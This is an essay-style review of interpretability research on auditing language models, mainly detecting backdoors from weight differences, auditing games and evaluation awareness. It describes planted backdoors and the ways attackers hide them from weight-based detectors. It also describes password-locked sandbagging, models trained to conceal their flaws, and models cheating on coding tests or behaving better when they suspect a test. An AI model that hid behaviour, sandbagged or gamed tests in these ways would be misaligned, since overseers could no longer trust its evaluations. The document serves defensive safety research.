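Ordinary models may also be easier to read than these comparisons imply. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of ordinary feedforward neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. Gao and colleagues think it plausible that sparse and dense models share many circuits. If they do, small readable models would show researchers what to look for in large ones. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, and studying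 models that only complete short pieces of Python cannot rule that out.

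## Use for the safety of large language models

Developers and outside auditors already test how language models behave before release. Reading a model's weights is worth the extra effort only if it reveals something those tests would miss, or makes something possible that testing alone does not.

Reverse-engineering might help make large language models safer in four ways. An auditor might find a mechanism that no test has triggered. The standard example is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger phrase. Testers who don't know the phrase are unlikely to try it, but the weights that respond to it are still in the model. An auditor might also predict how a model will behave on new kinds of input, remove a capability or goal by editing the weights, or support a claim that a dangerous mechanism is absent.

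These uses need very different amounts of understanding:

| Use | Must behaviour fix the weights? | Must the weights fix one account? | Must the parts match causal variables? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an untriggered mechanism | No | No, one good lead is enough | Only roughly, because a test can confirm the lead |
| Predict behaviour on new inputs | No | No, but the accounts that fit must agree about those inputs | Yes, for the variables that matter on those inputs |
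| Remove a capability or goal | No | No, but the editor must find every copy of the mechanism | Yes, for that capability and whatever shares weights with it |
| Show that a mechanism is absent | Only if the evidence is purely behavioural | Every account that fits must agree that it is absent | Yes, throughout the model |

The first column is mostly "no" because an auditor who has the weights doesn't need to infer them from behaviour.

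### Reading a backdoor from a weight change

Most safety work that reads weights directly is about fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. An auditor who has the weights from before and after fine-tuning can subtract one set from the other and explain only the difference, which is much less work than explaining the whole model.

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a small open model, to write code. Some versions had a backdoor that made the code send its web requests to a different address, for example one ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". A script compared each version's weights with the original's, without running either model, and listed the words the changes affected most. One row showed that where the model is about to write "test", the new weights favour "invalid". None of 22 clean versions showed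 this. A large language model then read this one-page list and a short statement of what the fine-tuning was meant to change, and judged whether the fine-tuning had done anything else that mattered for security.

The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and correctly described the change in each of the 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models. When Bulut deleted the rows that showed the backdoor, the reviewer flagged none of the 47, so its correct detections had relied on those rows.

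However, a test of behaviour that needs little compute did at least as well. Bulut ran the original and fine-tuned models on six ordinary tasks and gave the same reviewer a list of the words that had become more likely. It then flagged 46 of the 47, although the difference from 40 could be due to chance. The gap was much larger for 48 backdoored models fine-tuned with LoRA, of which the reviewer flagged 41 from the outputs and none from the weights. A simple rule-based script that read the weight page also did about as well as the language model.

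The method worked best on the kind of backdoor Bulut designed it for. It found 11 of 16 backdoors that switched to a look-alike address and none of 12 that changed a single character.

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looked for the trigger phrase instead of the hidden behaviour. If fine-tuning trains a model to detect a particular word, the early matrices that read words should change unusually strongly for that word. Khilar therefore scored every word in the vocabulary by how strongly the weight change acts on it. The raw scores are almost useless because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same directions whatever the task. The rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar corrected for this by comparing each word's score with its usual score in clean fine-tuned models.

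For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top candidate out of 49,152 was "ledger". Across two small models, the top candidate was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. But when Khilar restored every weight that the method had scanned to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The trace in those weights accompanies the backdoor but doesn't cause it. An auditor can therefore use the trace to find which phrase to test, but editing those weights would not remove the backdoor.

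### How an attacker can hide

Neither experiment shows that reading weights finds anything that comparing outputs would miss. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) provides better evidence by comparing weights, activations and outputs on the same backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about four billion parameters. Its best weight-based method finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed each layer's output, then estimates which words each direction makes more likely in the model's final output. In 11 of 12 settings, a word describing the hidden behaviour was among the method's top ten. The researchers had to know that word in advance, so this result measures how visible a backdoor is rather than how often an auditor would catch it.

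Comparing output probabilities detected ordinary backdoors as well as any other method. The researchers then trained the backdoored models to behave like the original model whenever the trigger was absent. After this training, comparing outputs or activations on ordinary text mostly failed, but the best weight-based method worked almost as well as before. So at least some backdoors are easier to detect in the weights than in a model's behaviour on ordinary text.

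Parameter symmetries are a weakness of weight comparisons. Suppose two neurons have incoming weights of 3 and 5, and an attacker swaps the neurons along with all their connections. The model computes the same function, but subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives 2 and −2. A real change of 0.1 would be hard to spot among differences this large. An auditor might be able to avoid this problem by matching up the neurons before subtracting. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that reordering neurons hid a backdoor from the weight-based methods, but not from the other two kinds. Training only the matrices that read from the model's main stream of activations also hid the backdoor, and no single method resisted every evasion.

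An attacker who knows the method can also train against it. When Khilar added the detection score to the training loss as a penalty, the method no longer found the trigger, and the backdoor worked as well as before.

False alarms are also possible. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger phrase, but with normal answers. Their method for finding triggers ranked the phrase just as highly in these harmless models. The method detects what a model has learned to recognize, so the auditor still has to test whether the phrase changes the model's behavior.

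Another option is to use the weight change to monitor a model while it runs. *Watch the Weights* (2025) takes the main directions of the change and flags prompts whose activations point unusually strongly along them, so the method needs activations as well as weights. It caught a median of 100% of backdoor uses, with few false alarms. But this kind of monitor can detect a backdoor only when somebody uses the trigger.

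*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) has the more general goal of answering any plain-language question about how two models differ. Its tests focus on simple changes that a single answer can describe. All these methods also need an earlier model to compare with. If a harmful goal arose during a model's original training, there may be no trustworthy earlier version.

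### Auditing games

Researchers who audit larger models mostly read activations. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour in versions of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters. For example, some models favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others flattered the user. They trained each behaviour in four ways, which gave 56 models, and taught the models not to confess.

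The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and sometimes had one extra tool. It made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using a second language model to write many varied texts for the audited model to continue. This tool did not examine the audited model's internals.

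Five tools gave the agent access to the model's internals, and all of them worked with activations. Whether they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Chat only | Average with internal tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Weaker | 40.2% | 46.9% |
| Conversations demonstrating it | Weaker | 33.5% | 34.4% |
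| Documents describing it | Stronger | – | 3.5 points below chat only |
| Conversations demonstrating it | Stronger | – | 3.8 points below chat only |

The agent caused some of the failures. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A sparse autoencoder found features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In a better case, the sparse autoencoder helped the agent detect a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1 of 16. With two of the tools that only sampled text, the agent detected the bias in 15 of 16 runs.

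These figures may not apply to flaws that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning may leave unusually clear traces. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that how easily researchers can interpret a planted flaw depends strongly on how they trained it into the model.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game that the UK AI Security Institute and the research group FAR.AI ran with human auditors. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. A red team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave them odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

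The auditors had 160 person-hours to study transcripts, try different prompts and use linear probes to look for signs of deception in the activations. They classified one model correctly, missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three honest models. The probes had correctly identified one of the sandbaggers, but they also responded to the odd habits, and the auditors found the results hard to trust.

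In a second phase, the auditors could also train the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved honest models too, and the auditors still got only two of the five right. Fine-tuning changes the weights without requiring anyone to understand them, and Taylor and colleagues recommend it for removing sandbagging in the short term. It is unclear from the game how much access to the activations helped, because there was only one team of auditors and no comparison team.

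### Internal evidence in system cards

Anthropic includes analyses of model internals in its system cards, the documents it publishes about a model's abilities and risks. According to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*, it trained a sparse autoencoder for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, using the activations of a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The autoencoder's features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Researchers used gradients to estimate which features affected the model's behavior.

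The November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 uses internal evidence to study whether the model knows it is being tested. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated tests, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that 43% of transcripts scored that high, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. This evidence comes from activations because it concerns the model's state on particular transcripts.

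Tests of behaviour alone could easily miss a model's suspicion that it is being tested if the model never mentions it. But cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how this suspicion changes the model's behaviour. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the tests make it look safer than it is, and readers can't tell from the 43% by how much.

In the September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explained why it had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It cited what models had done in recent incidents during cybersecurity tests.

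### Predicting and editing

There is much less evidence that anyone can predict a large model's behaviour on new kinds of input from its weights. The best example is still the small sparse model from OpenAI, whose bracket circuit let researchers correctly predict its mistakes on long lists. Methods based on activations often work poorly here too. Barez and colleagues report that steering vectors, which push a model's activations in a chosen direction, are often less effective on tasks that are similar but not identical to the original one.

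Editing has had more success. Barez and colleagues describe PISCES, a method that removes knowledge of a chosen subject, such as bomb-making, from the weights. PISCES uses a sparse autoencoder to find features related to the subject, then identifies the neurons whose outgoing weights contain those features. It makes the features' contributions negative and converts the result back into weights. This reduced accuracy on the chosen subjects almost to the level of guessing and left general abilities mostly intact. However, according to the survey, such edits may leave some of the knowledge accessible through certain prompts, with no sign that anything has gone wrong. A low test score after an edit therefore doesn't show that every copy of the knowledge was found.

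Parameter decomposition should make it easier to change one thing at a time. *Weights Read and Write Features* tested this by removing the components that most affected a chosen feature. In Qwen-3-8B, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when the researchers removed random components. For VPD, the method from the 67-million-parameter study, the figure was 0.9, slightly worse than random. Even the better method is far from precise, since the chosen feature changed only about 5% as much as the other features did, by the study's measure.

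### The gap in scale

*Weights Read and Write Features* also narrows the gap between the models that researchers have decomposed and the ones that people use, though by less than the size of Qwen-3-8B suggests, because the researchers decomposed only one of that model's matrices. That matrix has about 17 million weights, or 0.2% of the model's total. They also decomposed all 72 attention and feedforward matrices of GPT-2 small, using 442,368 components. Those matrices contain about 85 million weights, three times as many as VPD decomposed.

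The new method scales better partly because it drops the training objectives that VPD uses to make components removable in any combination. Those objectives gave mixed or harmful results in the researchers' tests. The components still have to reproduce a matrix's output on ordinary text, and they were easier to interpret than VPD's. In an odd-one-out test like the one in the VPD study, a language model judge was right 57% of the time for the new method's components of the Qwen matrix and 22% for VPD's components, while guessing would give 20%. An auditor who wants to rule something out would still need evidence that the components don't hide anything, which VPD's stricter tests were meant to provide.

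Llama 3.3 70B, the model used in both auditing experiments, is about 1,000 times the size of the model in the VPD study. Anthropic does not disclose the size of its strongest models, as *Behold Mythos!* (2026) notes of Claude Mythos 5, so outsiders cannot make the same comparison for them.

### How much understanding is enough?

Researchers disagree about whether to aim for complete understanding. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for using interpretability as a diagnostic tool. Doctors can diagnose many diseases without a full account of the body, so a diagnostic tool for AI might not need a full account of the network either. But it would have to catch most serious problems, including ones nobody had thought to look for. The tools tested in AuditBench fall well short of that, even on flaws that researchers planted.

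Late in 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned to partial methods that it judges by their usefulness. This makes failures easy to see, because researchers can compare a tool with simpler alternatives. In AuditBench, sampling more text worked better than reading activations. In Bulut's experiment, comparing outputs did at least as well as reading weights, except when the researchers had trained the backdoor to leave no trace on ordinary text, where the weight-based method was clearly better. People who study deceptive AI worry most about deliberately hidden behaviour, so a tool that is mediocre on average could still be worth having.

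According to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, transcoders and similar tools differ in form from the network they imitate, which makes it hard to work out which weights to change for a particular effect, or how the network will behave on a different kind of text. Goodfire's researchers therefore argue for explaining the network in terms of its own weights, which should help with both. This is a good reason to pursue the research, though so far the evidence that it helps comes from small models and a few edits.

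The case for complete understanding is strongest when someone wants to claim that a mechanism is absent. Barez and colleagues give the example of a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and finds no circuit for deception, although the circuit could be in the other 70%. They recommend that researchers state exactly what they searched, such as the connections with the top 10% of attribution scores, instead of claiming that no such circuit exists. A team that searches a transcoder or another imitation of the model could also miss a mechanism because the imitation lacks it.

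Critics of the more ambitious aim reply that complete understanding may never be practical, and that waiting for it would delay useful systems. Partial understanding combined with good behavioural safeguards might be safe enough for most purposes. Barez and colleagues conclude that interpretability should be one of several layers of defence, not a guarantee of safety by itself. I think that fits the evidence on backdoors especially well, since evasions that defeated one kind of method often failed against another.

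Even complete access to a model's weights may not be enough to prove that it has no backdoor. Khilar reviews cryptographic work showing that, for certain kinds of network, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient auditor could detect from the weights, given standard assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. For one class of deep networks, even an auditor with unlimited computing power would fail. These results assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. A backdoor installed by training on poisoned examples may be easier to find, because the network has to be able to learn the trigger. For a large model, a claim that there is no backdoor may therefore have to rest partly on knowing how the weights were produced.
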